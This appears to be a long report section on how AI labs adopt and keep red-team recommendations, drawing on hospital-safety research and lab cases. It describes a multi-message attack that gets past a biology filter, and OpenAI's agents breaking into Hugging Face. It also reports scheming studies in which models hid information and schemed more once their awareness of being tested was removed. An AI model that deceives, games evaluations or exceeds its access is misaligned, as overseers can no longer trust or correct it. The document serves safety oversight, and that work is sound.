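Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the company patched several weaknesses that the two institutes found in its classifiers. For one attack, the company decided that a patch was not enough and restructured the safeguard to address the whole class of weakness behind it. A redesign like this is far more useful than a patch because it can stop attacks that nobody has tried yet. But it only changes the system, so the next redesign could bring back the same class of weakness unless staff also start checking new safeguards for it.

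A clearer change of practice came a year later at OpenAI, after its agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had been monitoring its most advanced models when employees used them and during the main training runs, which it considered the riskiest work, but it had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it now required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models above a set capability. If staff cannot establish within 30 minutes that a highest-priority alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. In November, the company added in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it requires a safety review before a model moves from research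 to internal use, or from internal use to release.

These rules cover models that OpenAI hasn't built yet, and they give staff a reason to stop work. A red team might hope to bring about such rules with a well-written report, but these came only after a public break-in.

### Correcting an error or questioning the rule

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how people learn at work, offered a way to describe the difference in *Organizational Learning* (1978). In single-loop learning, people notice a wrong result and correct what they are doing, but leave their goals and standards alone. In double-loop learning, they also change the standards or assumptions that led to the mistake. The usual example of a single loop is a thermostat that turns on the heating whenever a room falls below 20 degrees. In a double loop, somebody would also ask why the setting is 20, or why the company heats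 the room when nobody uses it.

Most of the gpt-oss recommendations led to single-loop learning. OpenAI measured the model's abilities better but did not change how it gets from scores to a verdict of High, even though the request for criteria gave it a reason to examine that step. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in looks more like double-loop learning, because the company gave up its assumption that only certain kinds of work needed monitoring. It also said it needed an approach that goes beyond its current Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's redesign is harder to classify, because the company kept the same goal but dropped an assumption about how to reach it.

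Argyris also tried to explain why organisations so rarely question their own rules. *Double Loop Learning in Organizations* (1977) describes a company that lost more than $100 million on a product. At least five employees had known it was failing six years before top management dropped it. They had written memos, but middle managers found the news hard to believe and passed it up slowly and in softened form, partly to avoid embarrassing anyone. Argyris and Schön drew mostly on cases from their own teaching and consulting, so the idea is well known but less well tested. Still, outsiders can easily guard against softening. If a finding calls a rule into question, they should send it in their own words to the person who can change the rule, as well as to the engineers. METR's recommendations went to both OpenAI's researchers and its Safety Advisory Group.

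Double-loop learning is not always better. A lab that reconsidered its danger thresholds whenever a model came close to one would learn something, but it wouldn't make anyone safer. Labs should question their thresholds before the results come in. METR would ideally like developers to publish thresholds and not update them for each new model.

### Stronger and weaker remedies

A recommendation can question the right rule and still propose a remedy that nobody will follow. To avoid this, people who investigate hospital accidents can use a hierarchy of corrective actions, which ranks remedies by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The US Department of Veterans Affairs developed the hierarchy, and the National Patient Safety Foundation later recommended it in its guide *RCA²* (2015).

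Suppose a nurse injects concentrated potassium, which can stop the heart, because its vial looks like a vial of salt water. The hierarchy ranks memos, training sessions, warnings and new written policies as weak remedies, because a tired nurse may not remember them. Buying potassium in vials that look different is an intermediate remedy, and so are checklists and extra staff. Taking concentrated potassium off the ward is a strong one, because nurses there can't pick it up by mistake. The foundation's guide tells investigators to include at least one strong or intermediate action.

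Investigators often choose weak actions anyway. In *Are Root Cause Analyses Recommendations Effective and Sustainable?* (2018), Peter Hibbert and colleagues rated 1,137 recommendations from 227 hospital investigations in the Australian state of Victoria as strong (8%), medium (44%) or weak (48%). A memo takes little effort, and the hospital can show that it sent one. The ranking rests more on engineering experience than on trials comparing kinds of remedy, so it is best to treat it as a sensible default.

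The hierarchy shows that a new rule isn't always the best outcome. A sentence in a lab's release policy saying that staff must test for split-up questions is a new written policy, which is a weak action. The rule becomes strong if the release software won't publish a model until the tests have passed. This kind of control is easier to add at AI labs than in hospitals, because so much of a lab's work already runs through software that can block a step. But it is also easier to undo. A nurse can't easily put potassium back on the ward, while an engineer with the right permissions may be able to switch off a release check in a minute, so the lab needs to record who does so and why.

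### One finding in three versions

For example, the red team whose nine-message attack beat a lab's biology filter would start its report with its evidence and the version of the filter it attacked, whatever it recommends. The recommendation that follows could take three forms. The dates assume that the team reports on 1 March.

The first version asks for a patch.

> Change the filter so it checks the whole conversation. *Owner:* the engineer who maintains the filter. *Deadline:* a reply by 8 March and a repair by 22 March. *Evidence of completion:* we repeat the attack 100 times and get no usable answer, and the filter blocks no more harmless biology questions than before. *If the lab refuses:* the owner explains in writing why the repair is unnecessary or too costly, and which other safeguard covers the gap.

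The number of attempts matters because an attack that fails 20 times out of 20 could still have a true success rate as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 failures in a row, that upper limit falls to about 3%. Without the condition about harmless questions, the quickest way to pass would be a filter that blocks everything to do with biology.

The second version asks for a test.

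> Build a suite of split-up questions and run it on every new version of the model or the filter. *Owner:* the manager of the safeguards team, who names a maintainer and a deputy. *Deadline:* a reply by 31 March and a first full run by 30 April. *Evidence of completion:* dated results for two successive versions, the second run without our help, and one run in which the suite detects a filter that the lab weakened on purpose. *If the lab refuses:* the manager explains in writing how the lab would notice if this weakness came back.

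Running the tests on a weakened filter shows whether they can still detect a failure. If every test has passed for a year, the filters may be good, or the tests may have stopped working months ago.

The third version asks for a release rule.

> The release software should block every model's launch until the model passes the suite at a pass mark fixed in advance. Exceptions need a signature and a written reason from an executive who is not responsible for the launch. *Owner:* the executive in charge of release procedure. *Deadline:* a decision by 31 May, in force for the first major release after 30 June. *Evidence of completion:* a trial launch that the software blocks, and the record of the next real launch, including any exceptions. If the lab refuses, the owner gives the reason in writing and sets a date to reconsider.

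The red team should send all three as separate, numbered items. The engineer can start on the patch while senior people argue about the release rule, and the lab can't report the finding as closed after doing only the easiest one. Separate items are also easier to track. If the team sent only the release rule, the lab might spend until May discussing it while the hole stays open.

Two objections apply mainly to the third version. The first is the self-review threat. The wording above is meant to avoid it by stating what the rule must achieve and how the lab can prove it, and the executive should be free to propose another way of meeting the same test. The second is that rules accumulate. If every red team adds a condition for release, launches will slow down and executives will get used to signing exceptions. A release rule is worth asking for when the weakness could easily return, for instance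 through a routine change of filter, but a patch is usually enough for a one-off mistake in a configuration file.

The line about refusal may be the most useful part of the form, since a lab will sometimes be right to refuse. OpenAI gave a good example when it declined some of the recommendations on gpt-oss. One urgent recommendation was to compare the results with the refusals of its closed models. OpenAI replied that the comparison would reveal little, because in past testing those models had not refused nearly all of the tasks in question. A reviewer can check that reason. If the reason is only "out of scope for this release", she has nothing to check, and the best response is to ask which release it will be in scope for.

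## Handing the practice over to the lab

When a lab first agrees to test every new model for split-up questions, only the red team knows how to do it well. The engineer who maintains the filter has the team's transcripts and can repeat the nine-message attack, but she may not know why the team settled on nine messages or how it decided that 14 of the 20 answers were usable. A handover gives her time to learn this while she can still ask the red team.

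Some work should stay with outside assessors. Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) distinguishes assessors who test a model by their own methods from those who add to a lab's capacity for internal testing. A lab loses nothing by taking over the second kind of work. If it took over METR's evaluations, however, it would gain a good test but no longer have METR's independent assessment of its models.

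### Five steps

The table shows how the handover would work for the suite of split-up questions, assuming that lab engineers build the suite and the red team supplies attacks and advice.

| Step | What the lab receives | When to move on | Sign of a failed transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders demonstrate | Attacks, transcripts and the team's reasons for each choice | The engineer gets the attack to work from the written instructions alone | She can do it only with the red team on the phone |
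| Both sides run the tests together | Test data and code, and practice in scoring unclear answers | The engineer and the red team score 50 answers separately and agree on at least 45 | The red team settles every doubtful case |
| Lab staff run the tests while outsiders watch | Decisions about which attacks to add and which failures should delay a launch | Staff test a new model unprompted, and detect a filter that a colleague has weakened on purpose | The red team steps in to keep a launch on schedule |
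| Lab staff run the tests alone | Upkeep, the budget and the job of training a successor | Staff have tested two successive models, one of them with the deputy in charge | Staff skip a run, or the suite still contains only the red team's original attacks |
| Outsiders return to check | Attacks that the red team had kept back | The two sides fix the date of the next visit | The filter passes the suite but fails against the new attacks |

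OpenAI already expects red teams to supply data for building evaluations, and a lab can take over data and code quickly. Its engineers need longer to learn the red team's judgement. Suppose the chatbot answers a split-up question but leaves out one step. An engineer scores the answer as harmless, while a biologist on the red team scores it as usable because the missing step is in any textbook. No scoring guide will cover every such case, so the two of them should score answers separately and then discuss the ones on which they differ. They should do this before the red team leaves, because if the engineer still can't score answers reliably after several rounds, the lab will need a biologist of its own or a standing contract with one.

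The numbers in the table are only suggestions, but the two sides should agree on some numbers before they begin. Otherwise the red team will declare the handover complete in its last week simply because its time is running out.

A red team that is watching will find it hard to stay silent when lab staff are about to overlook a broken test, especially just before a launch. But if the team speaks up, nobody will learn whether the staff would have noticed the problem themselves. In a rehearsal with a weakened filter, the team can safely stay silent, because nothing dangerous reaches the public if the staff miss the problem.

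The team should also keep some attacks back, in case the filter has become good at blocking the sixty in the suite and little else. When the team returns, it can try twenty attacks the lab has never seen, add them to the suite, and write new ones for the next visit. Because the team trained the staff, somebody else should judge how good the suite is.

After a handover, the lab and the outside team sometimes have to run the tests together again for a week or two. For example, the old scoring may make no sense if the lab's next product is an agent that works for hours on its own instead of answering in a chat.

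### One expert and two trainees

The closest study of a handover like this comes from the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which runs hospitals and clinics for veterans. In 2009 the VA was bringing mental health care into its primary care clinics. Eight of the clinics seemed unlikely to manage the change without help, so a research project gave them facilitators, who help a workplace adopt a new practice by identifying obstacles, running meetings and winning over its leaders. *From novice to expert* (Ritchie, Parker and Kirchner, 2021) describes how one experienced facilitator from outside passed her skills to two insiders.

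The outsider was JoAnn Kirchner, a physician and one of the paper's three authors. The insiders were a psychologist and a social worker from the VA's regional networks, who were new to facilitation and spent half their working time on it. Kirchner did most of her teaching in the first three months, while the trainees gathered information about the clinics. Around the fourth month, she and the trainees began meeting clinic staff, and she led every meeting and call. Over the next eight months they worked together, and she gradually let the trainees lead more. By the end of the first year she thought they could manage alone, but she remained available for advice until the project ended in November 2011.

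Kirchner explained her thinking aloud, such as why she had responded to somebody as she did. Before a meeting she asked the trainees what obstacles they expected, and afterwards she asked what they had noticed. If a meeting went wrong, she sometimes took it over and then gave it back. She said part of the skill was knowing when to "get out of the way and just hold your breath". One trainee wished she had received much more information at the beginning, a problem that a red team can easily fix.

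The two trainees needed different handovers. One was early in her career and kept relying on Kirchner after she no longer needed to. The other began working independently so soon that Kirchner learned of some of her activities only when they next met, although in the second year she came back for three months of help with difficult clinics. A red team may meet both kinds of engineer. An engineer who still asks the team to approve every score has not taken over the tests. If she stops asking, she may have mastered the tests or dropped the awkward ones, and the team can find out which only by looking at her results.

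Kirchner spent little time on some of the skills that matter most after an expert leaves. Ritchie and colleagues counted how often she helped each of her two trainees with each of 22 skills. Monitoring whether a clinic carried out the programme, fitting the programme into the wider system, and withdrawing from a clinic each came up fewer than ten times with each trainee. Training other people came up fewer than ten times with one of them. An engineer who takes over a test suite will need to train her deputy, so the red team should watch her do it.

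The project compared its eight clinics with eight others that had no facilitators. Ritchie (2015), in *Proceedings of the 8th Annual Conference on the Science of Dissemination*, reports that in the facilitated clinics the programme reached more people, staff adopted it more widely, its quality was higher and it followed the evidence more closely. This is encouraging evidence for sending facilitators, but the comparison can't show that the staged handover helped, because no clinic had Kirchner in charge throughout. The evidence on the handover itself comes from one expert and two trainees, though it is unusually detailed, with 85 hour-long interviews over 30 months. *Enhancing implementation of measurement-based mental health care in primary care* describes a randomised trial that VA researchers have also designed, in which six of 12 sites get outside facilitators who work with an inside team.

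If Apollo followed Kirchner's timetable, its four months at OpenAI would end at about the time the trainees first began to lead. A test suite is probably quicker to hand over than the ability to persuade a reluctant clinic, and OpenAI's engineers already know how to run tests. But Kirchner was in an easier position than Apollo, because she worked for the same department as the trainees and did not have to publish a verdict on them. Four months could be enough for the first three steps if Apollo began the handover as soon as it had something ready, but not if it waited until it had finished its reports.

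### Michigan, and an attempt to match it

Larger studies show how a practice fares across many workplaces once local staff run it. Doctors in intensive care often give drugs through a central line, a tube that runs into a large vein, and bacteria that enter along the tube can cause a fatal bloodstream infection. Peter Pronovost of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues set out to prevent these infections in Michigan and reported the results in *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (2006).

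Each intensive care unit chose a doctor and a nurse to lead the work, and Pronovost's team coached them through regular conference calls and meetings. Staff followed five practices when inserting or caring for a catheter, including washing their hands and cleaning the patient's skin with chlorhexidine. If a doctor skipped one, a colleague could stop the procedure unless it was an emergency. In the 103 units that reported data, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 within 18 months. The median rate fell from 2.7 to zero.

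Pronovost and colleagues followed up on the units in *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units* (2010). By then the units were supposed to teach the practices to new staff themselves, and to collect and report their own infection figures every month. Ninety of the 103 units took part, and their average infection rate three years after starting was 1.1. This is good evidence that a practice can last when local staff run it, though neither study had a comparison group, and the 13 missing units may have done worse. The units also kept reporting their figures, so they knew somebody would notice if infections rose.

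In *Explaining Michigan* (2011), Mary Dixon-Woods and colleagues looked back at why the programme had worked. In their account, units joined partly because others were joining, and their leaders got to know one another and did not want to fall behind. Staff stopped regarding infections as an unavoidable part of intensive care. Monthly figures showed them how they were doing, and the organisers put pressure on units that didn't keep up. Many people had instead credited a "simple checklist", according to *The NASSS framework for ex post theorisation of technology-supported change in healthcare*. Dixon-Woods and colleagues worked out their explanation after the event, so it is more plausible than it is tested.

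England tried to repeat the success between 2009 and 2011 with a programme called Matching Michigan. In *'Matching Michigan'*, Julian Bion and colleagues (2013) analysed data from 196 adult intensive care units and 19 for children. The units joined in four groups at different times, so the researchers could check whether infections fell faster after a group was trained. In adult units the rate fell 60%, from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days, but it had already been falling, and training did not speed up the decline. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care also fell. Bion and colleagues concluded that the improvement was probably part of a general decline in hospital infections.

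Dixon-Woods, Leslie and colleagues (2013), in *Explaining Matching Michigan*, interviewed 98 staff and observed 19 units, 17 of which were in the programme. One of the 17 transformed how it worked, five did more of what they were already doing, and 11 changed little. England had already run national campaigns against hospital infections. Some staff thought those campaigns were heavy-handed, and many saw little need for another programme. Units did more when they had good data of their own and leaders who could get colleagues to agree.

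The English result also suggests that some of the fall in Michigan may have come from a trend that nobody measured. A lab can take two easy steps before the handover begins. It should run the red team's attacks on several older versions of its filter to see whether the filter was already improving. It should also ask staff what they already do about the problem, because they will resent a new routine that duplicates an old one.

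The measurements need as much care as the practice. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* notes that English units varied widely in how they detected, diagnosed and reported infections, and that England set up a standard national surveillance system in response. Two teams at a lab could disagree in the same way about what counts as a usable answer, and the team with the stricter scorers would appear to have the worse filter.

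### What is different at an AI lab

Central lines changed little between 2006 and 2009, but AI models change far more quickly. Apollo Research's *A Science of Scheming* lists assessments of seven OpenAI models between August 2025 and July 2026, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol. Kirchner needed about that long to get her trainees working independently. An engineer who took over a test in August would have had plenty of practice by July, but some of what she learned from the first model might have misled her about the seventh. A lab therefore needs to learn to make new tests as well as run the old ones.

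Secrecy removes much of what helped in Michigan. The doctors and nurses leading the work could compare notes with their counterparts in other hospitals. Engineers at two labs who run similar tests usually can't, and an evaluator who works at both may not be allowed to tell one what she saw at the other. Secrecy also slows the early steps, because a lab will hesitate to let outsiders practise on its newest model. Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) suggests that a lab and its evaluators develop their methods together on an old training run, where a leak would do less harm. Alternatively, the lab could pick two versions of a model that were close together in training but behaved differently, and share only the training data used between them. Either would suit the first two steps of a handover, which aren't tied to a launch date.

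There are also too few frontier labs for a study like Bion's. A lab could run a rough version by introducing the tests for its coding agent in one quarter and for its chatbot in the next, and comparing what the two teams catch while only the first has the tests. The comparison would be weak, since the products differ and the teams talk to each other, but better than comparing this year with last.

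The hardest difference to overcome is that AI labs have no agreed outcome measure, such as a rate of safety failures per thousand hours of use. English hospitals may have counted bloodstream infections unevenly, but doctors agreed on what to count. If a lab's staff take over a set of tests and find fewer failures the next year, the models may have become safer, the tests may have gone out of date, or the models may have learned to recognise the tests.

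### Inspect, and what software can pass on

Software is the easiest part of an evaluation to hand over. In May 2024 UK AISI made its testing software, Inspect, free for anyone to use and modify. Researchers can use it to give a model a multi-step task, score the results, compare models and keep a detailed log. More than 240 people have since contributed to the code, according to UK AISI's post announcing its Engineering Playbook, a guide to the rest of its testing system.

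Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* explains that Apollo tried Inspect internally for three months before deciding to retire its own evaluation software and build all its new evaluations on Inspect. It did so partly to avoid duplicating other people's effort. METR has built its own platform on top of Inspect. Both organisations can now add to the software and adapt it without waiting for UK AISI, as a team should be able to do after a handover.

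However, these are transfers from one outsider to another. UK AISI's post names Apollo, METR and other government bodies as users, but no frontier AI lab. Labs may well use Inspect without announcing it, and they would have a good reason to use it. If a red team and a lab's engineer both work in Inspect, the engineer can run the team's tests on the day she receives them, without translating them into another system.

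A lab that adopted Inspect would depend on UK AISI much less than it would on a visiting red team, because it could keep a copy of the code and maintain it alone. Someone still has to do the maintenance, and for Inspect Evals, a companion library of more than 200 ready-made tests, that is now Generality Labs, a London nonprofit. According to its *Inspect Evals* page, it accepts changes only from contributors it has approved in advance. Anyone else who finds a faulty test can report it and send in the logs, but a lab that needed a quick fix would have to repair its own copy.

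UK AISI released the Playbook because the software alone was not enough. Researchers also need somewhere safe to run untrusted code, a way to track what they ask of each model and what it costs, and enough computing power. UK AISI says that people rarely document this infrastructure, and that every team attempting serious evaluation builds it from scratch. A large lab probably has most of it already. It is more likely to lack the judgement to tell a good test of a dangerous ability from a poor one. People still have to learn that judgement from one another.

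### The scheming tests at OpenAI

Apollo's joint work with OpenAI in 2025 went further into a lab's own systems. They built tests for "covert actions", in which a model deliberately withholds or distorts information that matters to its task. They used covert actions as a stand-in for scheming and found them in models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They then trained versions of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to read a short set of rules against deception and reason about the rules before acting. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of cases in o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% in o4-mini. These results came from 26 evaluations that different researchers had built separately from the training tasks.

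OpenAI did most of the training and provided the infrastructure. Apollo led the evaluations and analysis, built training environments, and connected its tools to OpenAI's systems. Both teams had the training and test data. Apollo could also read a limited amount of the models' private reasoning, but only during the project. This arrangement matches the second step of a handover, when both sides run the work together. After the project, OpenAI had the data and experience using it, so it should have been able to repeat much of the work. OpenAI says it included the scheming tests in a pilot of safety evaluations across different labs, which is the clearest public sign that the tests stayed in use after the project.

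In April 2025 OpenAI also added sandbagging and undermining safeguards to its frontier safety framework as "research categories". OpenAI uses this term for abilities that could lead to severe harm but don't yet meet its criteria for tracking. It is still developing tests and threat models for them. Research categories don't carry the commitments that apply when a model reaches High in a tracked category such as biology. So the framework gives OpenAI's staff a reason to study scheming, but much less support if they want to delay a launch over a bad result. The place of these two categories in the framework may not be permanent either, since OpenAI was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026).

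OpenAI now runs some related checks itself. Its *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model before staff start using it, and monitoring of everything Astra and similar models do, including their chains of thought. These checks look more like routine work than the 2025 project did, because they are a regular part of developing and using each model. OpenAI has not said whether the blocking evaluation includes any of the tests it developed with Apollo, or who keeps those tests up to date.

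Apollo has kept testing OpenAI's models for scheming, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 Sol and then, as Forkast reports, Astra. OpenAI may want a second opinion on work that its own staff can do, or it may still need Apollo to do the work. It could show whether its staff can do the work by having them update the tests and run them on a new model, publishing the results, and then letting Apollo look for what they had missed. The difference matters when an outsider can't reach a conclusion. In February 2026, Apollo declined to give any formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, and a lab that relied on Apollo alone would have launched such a model with no answer about scheming.

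A lab that takes over Apollo's tests also needs Apollo's judgement about when to distrust a good score. The 2025 rate of 0.4% can make the problem look closer to solved than it is, because the trained models had also become better at recognising that they were in a test. When the researchers removed this recognition from a model's reasoning, the model schemed more. OpenAI also tried the training on an internal set of realistic conversations, where it measured deception differently, and deception fell only from 31.4% to 14.2%. The lab's employees probably learn this judgement best by working through suspicious transcripts with somebody who has seen many of them.

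Apollo Research proposes that labs start immediately by running a fixed set of tests from an outside evaluator on partly trained versions of a model and returning the records. Apollo would prefer direct access, which lets an evaluator follow up on anything that looks odd. But having the lab run the tests helps with a handover, because its staff get used to testing during training, when they can still change the model. They would still depend on Apollo for new tests, so at least one of them should write some with Apollo's researchers before the four months are over.

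## Building the practice into the lab's routine, and how it erodes

A lab's staff can learn to run a test well during a handover and still stop running it within a year. Whether they keep running it depends on who is responsible for it, what happens when somebody skips it, and how much other work they have that week. Researchers have followed changes in factories, hospitals and offices for long enough to see many of them fade. AI labs have a shorter history, but Anthropic has rewritten its main safety policy often enough since 2023 to be a useful case.

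### How a change becomes normal work

In *Creating Long-Term Organizational Change* (1982), Paul Goodman and James Dean reported that only about a third of the change programmes that organisations had successfully introduced persisted to a reasonable degree four or five years later. They described five stages by which a practice takes hold. People first know about it, then do it, and then come to prefer it. (Preferring it is a separate stage because people also do things they dislike while a manager is watching.) In the fourth stage, they see colleagues doing it and agree that it is the proper way to work. In the fifth, they share the value behind it.

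For example, an engineer who runs the red team's suite of split-up questions only because the red team is coming back in June has reached the second stage. Her own team has reached the fourth stage if everyone in the room gives a new colleague odd looks for suggesting that they skip the suite before a launch.

Carl May and Tracy Finch were more interested in the work people do to keep a practice going. Their normalisation process theory, set out in *Implementing, Embedding, and Integrating Practices* (2009), grew out of studies of new technology in health care and has four parts. Coherence is understanding what a practice is for and how it differs from the old way. Cognitive participation is agreeing to take part and bringing in others. Collective action is carrying out the practice with the skills and resources it needs. Reflexive monitoring is judging whether the practice is worth the trouble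 and adjusting it.

A lab may manage some of these and neglect the rest. Its engineers might run the suite every week without knowing why the questions are split into pieces, and if some of the tests broke, nobody would know which ones mattered. Researchers mostly use the theory to organise interviews about changes that have already happened, so it is better for spotting what is missing than for predicting what will last.

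David Buchanan and colleagues, who were studying reform in Britain's National Health Service, reviewed the wider literature in *No Going Back* (2005). They listed eleven kinds of influence on whether a change lasts, including money, leadership, politics, timing and the nature of the change itself. The importance of each depends on the setting, so they did not prescribe a method. They also pointed out that sustaining a practice can be a mistake once circumstances have made it obsolete.

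*The Sustainability of New Programs and Innovations* (Shannon Wiltsey Stirman and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 125 studies, mostly of health programmes. Staff more often kept part of a programme than all of it, even when they had started with all of it. Many of the studies did not define "sustained", and many relied on staff reports of their own practice. A lab would probably keep the parts of the suite that run automatically and drop the parts that take judgement, such as writing new attacks and scoring unclear answers.

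### Making somebody responsible

Evidence from corporate diversity programmes suggests that a lab trying to change how people work should start by making somebody responsible for the result, rather than with training, as labs often do. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (2006), Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly examined which of these programmes changed who became a manager. They used staffing figures that 708 private workplaces had filed with the US government between 1971 and 2002, and surveyed the workplaces to learn when each had adopted which programme, so they could compare each workplace before and after.

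After a workplace set up a diversity committee, the odds that a manager was a white woman rose by about 19%. If white women had held 10% of management jobs, that rise would take them to just under 12%. The odds rose by about 27% for black women and 12% for black men. Appointing full-time diversity staff raised the odds for all three groups by 11% to 14%. Diversity training did little, and the odds for black women fell by about 7% after it. Training, networking and mentoring all worked better where the employer had also made somebody responsible for diversity.

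Companies chose their own programmes, so a new chief executive who cared about the subject might have both appointed the committee and promoted more women. The study also measured whether programmes worked, not whether they lasted. Still, the likely reason for the result applies to labs too. A committee, unlike a trainer, is still there the next year to check the figures and ask why they haven't changed.

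Anthropic gives this kind of responsibility to one person, its Responsible Scaling Officer. Under the company's frontier safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the officer approves decisions to train or release models, makes sure the policy has enough resources, and handles reports that staff have broken it. But one officer for a whole company is unlikely to notice when one suite of tests stops working, so the officer needs staff who are each responsible for a particular practice.

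### Six things to look for

The table turns the research into things that outsiders could ask a lab to show them.

| What to look for | Condition it meets | For the suite of split-up questions | How a deadline could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| An owner | Somebody is responsible | The suite is in one manager's job description, and she has a deputy | She gets launch work as well and puts the suite second |
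| A budget | People have the means to do the work | Ten hours a week of an engineer's time, and computing power that other teams can't use | A colleague borrows the engineer "until the launch" |
| An automatic test | People do it every time | The suite runs on each new version without anybody starting it | Staff see the failure and carry on |
| A release gate | Everyone accepts that nobody launches without it | The release software blocks a model that has not passed | An executive signs an exception, or staff lower the pass mark |
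| A clause in the safety framework | The lab has committed itself to the purpose | A public promise to test for split-up questions before every major release | Staff decide that this release is not major |
| Training for new staff | People know the practice and understand it | New engineers carry out the nine-message attack in their first month | The lab postpones the training |

Of these, a release gate that depends on an automatic test should survive deadlines best, because it is the hardest to skip. If the lab relies on training or a written clause, a busy engineer can skip the test suite by doing nothing. An automatic test runs even if she forgets it, but she can ignore the result. To get past a release gate, someone has to change the software or sign an exception, which puts their name on the decision.

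An owner is the next hardest to remove, because she will at least notice and object. The budget is the easiest to divert to other work, especially the staff. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research group GovAI, Williams and Freund suggest that the company could commit to minimum staffing or investment for its safety goals. A published minimum would make it harder to reassign an engineer quietly.

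Nobody has compared the six at AI labs, so this order rests on reasoning and on what hospital investigators have learned about strong and weak remedies. Anthropic's biology filters fit the order fairly well. In the post announcing the third version of its policy, Anthropic (2026) credits the earlier versions with pushing it to build these filters. They have been in use since May 2025, and they work on live traffic, so nobody has to remember to apply them. In a reply to a critic, reproduced by Mowshowitz, Amodei complains that the filters also block harmless biology and that competitors use this against Anthropic when selling their own models. Anthropic kept the filters even after rewriting the policy that led to them.

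The more a failed test would hurt the lab, the more its staff will want to find that the model passed. Red teams may overlook this when they ask for a gate. Williams and Freund report that this pressure was one of Anthropic's reasons for changing its policy, because a model that crossed a high threshold could have forced the company into very expensive safeguards or a pause. A lab can reduce the pressure by having people outside the launch team score the tests and by allowing limited releases. Amodei says Anthropic had its first Mythos models in February 2026 but offered them only to selected partners until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards.

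A gate also needs someone who can keep it closed when doing so is expensive. After Anthropic filed to go public, Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, advised investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would remain if the company missed a revenue target.

### How practices erode

When an insider partner leaves, whether for a better job or because the lab dismisses her, as OpenAI did with three safety researchers, the test usually stays, but her colleagues lose the reason for it. They see a two-hour job that has never failed, and one of them proposes dropping it. Growth can have the same effect, because if a lab doubles its staff in a year, half of the people there never saw the attack that led to the test. A paragraph beside the code, describing the original attack and what would justify retiring the test, would help in both cases.

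Deadlines work against prevention because a lab can see how late a launch is and how much money the delay loses, but nobody can point to the accident that a test prevented. A single skipped test matters little if the lab has a quiet month afterwards to catch up, but new models now arrive so often that quiet months may be rare. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* cites a Financial Times report from April 2025 that OpenAI had cut safety testing time from months to days. The year before, a safety researcher at a leading lab told Obsolete that voluntary rules would work only until companies came close to human-level AI, when competition would take over.

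Some tests become useless even though staff still run them faithfully. Anthropic says its models now pass most of the quick biology tests it can run, so it can no longer use those tests to argue that the risk is low, though passing them doesn't show that the risk is high. The company supported a long trial in a real laboratory to find out, but stronger models were available by the time such studies finished.

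AI may help with this because it can produce new attacks quickly. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) compares an automated red-teaming system with outsiders who competed for cash rewards to get past the company's biology filters. On eight questions and three generations of filter, the system beat the best human attempt in 23 of 24 comparisons and equalled it in the other. It needed a day or two each time, while the competitions ran for weeks or months. Anthropic judged the results itself and has promised to publish more detail. A lab with such a system could write new split-up questions for every filter, although it would still want attacks from people whose approaches differ from its own model's.

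The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a slower kind of erosion in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Rubber rings sealed the joints of the space shuttle's booster rockets, and the engineers who designed the joints didn't expect hot gas to damage the rings. After the second flight, in 1981, they found that it had. They studied the damage, calculated that the seal still had a safety margin, and accepted it. The damage came back on later flights, sometimes worse, and each time they accepted more of it, partly because the earlier shuttles had landed safely. On a cold morning in January 1986, a joint failed and seven astronauts died.

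Vaughan called this the **normalisation of deviance**. She concluded that the people involved had mostly followed NASA's rules, which should worry any lab that trusts its procedure for exceptions. Suppose a filter has to block 98% of the test suite. One version blocks 97%, an executive signs an exception, and nothing bad happens. The next version blocks 95%, and the people at the meeting compare it with 97% instead of the required 98%. To prevent this, the lab can make every exception expire at the next release and always show the original pass mark beside the new score. It could also refer a second consecutive exception to the board.

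A team can also let a practice lapse while working harder than ever. Nelson Repenning and John Sterman explained how in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (2001), using a model they built from case studies of companies trying to improve manufacturing and product development. A team under pressure can deal with today's problems or improve its methods so that fewer problems arise. The benefits of improvement and the harm from neglecting it both take time to appear, so cutting improvement work looks like a gain at first.

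For example, a safeguards team has 100 hours a week. It handles six incidents at ten hours each and spends the other 40 hours updating its tests and filters, which is just enough to hold incidents at six. Then a launch takes 20 hours a week for two months, and the team cuts its updating to 20 hours. Incidents stay at six for several weeks because the old tests still mostly work, and the manager concludes that the team had time to spare. By the end of the launch, out-of-date tests are letting more faults through, and there are eight incidents a week. The team gets its 20 hours back, but incidents now take 80 hours a week. That leaves only 20 for updating, so the cut that the manager meant to last two months becomes permanent and incidents keep rising.

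Repenning and Sterman called this a capability trap. To get out, the team needs more people temporarily, or permission to let other work slip. Anthropic did both in late 2026, according to Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security when it delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and began moving more than 100 others. It had also found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. But if those employees return to their old teams once training starts, the lab will have to find the hours for upkeep somewhere else.

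### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

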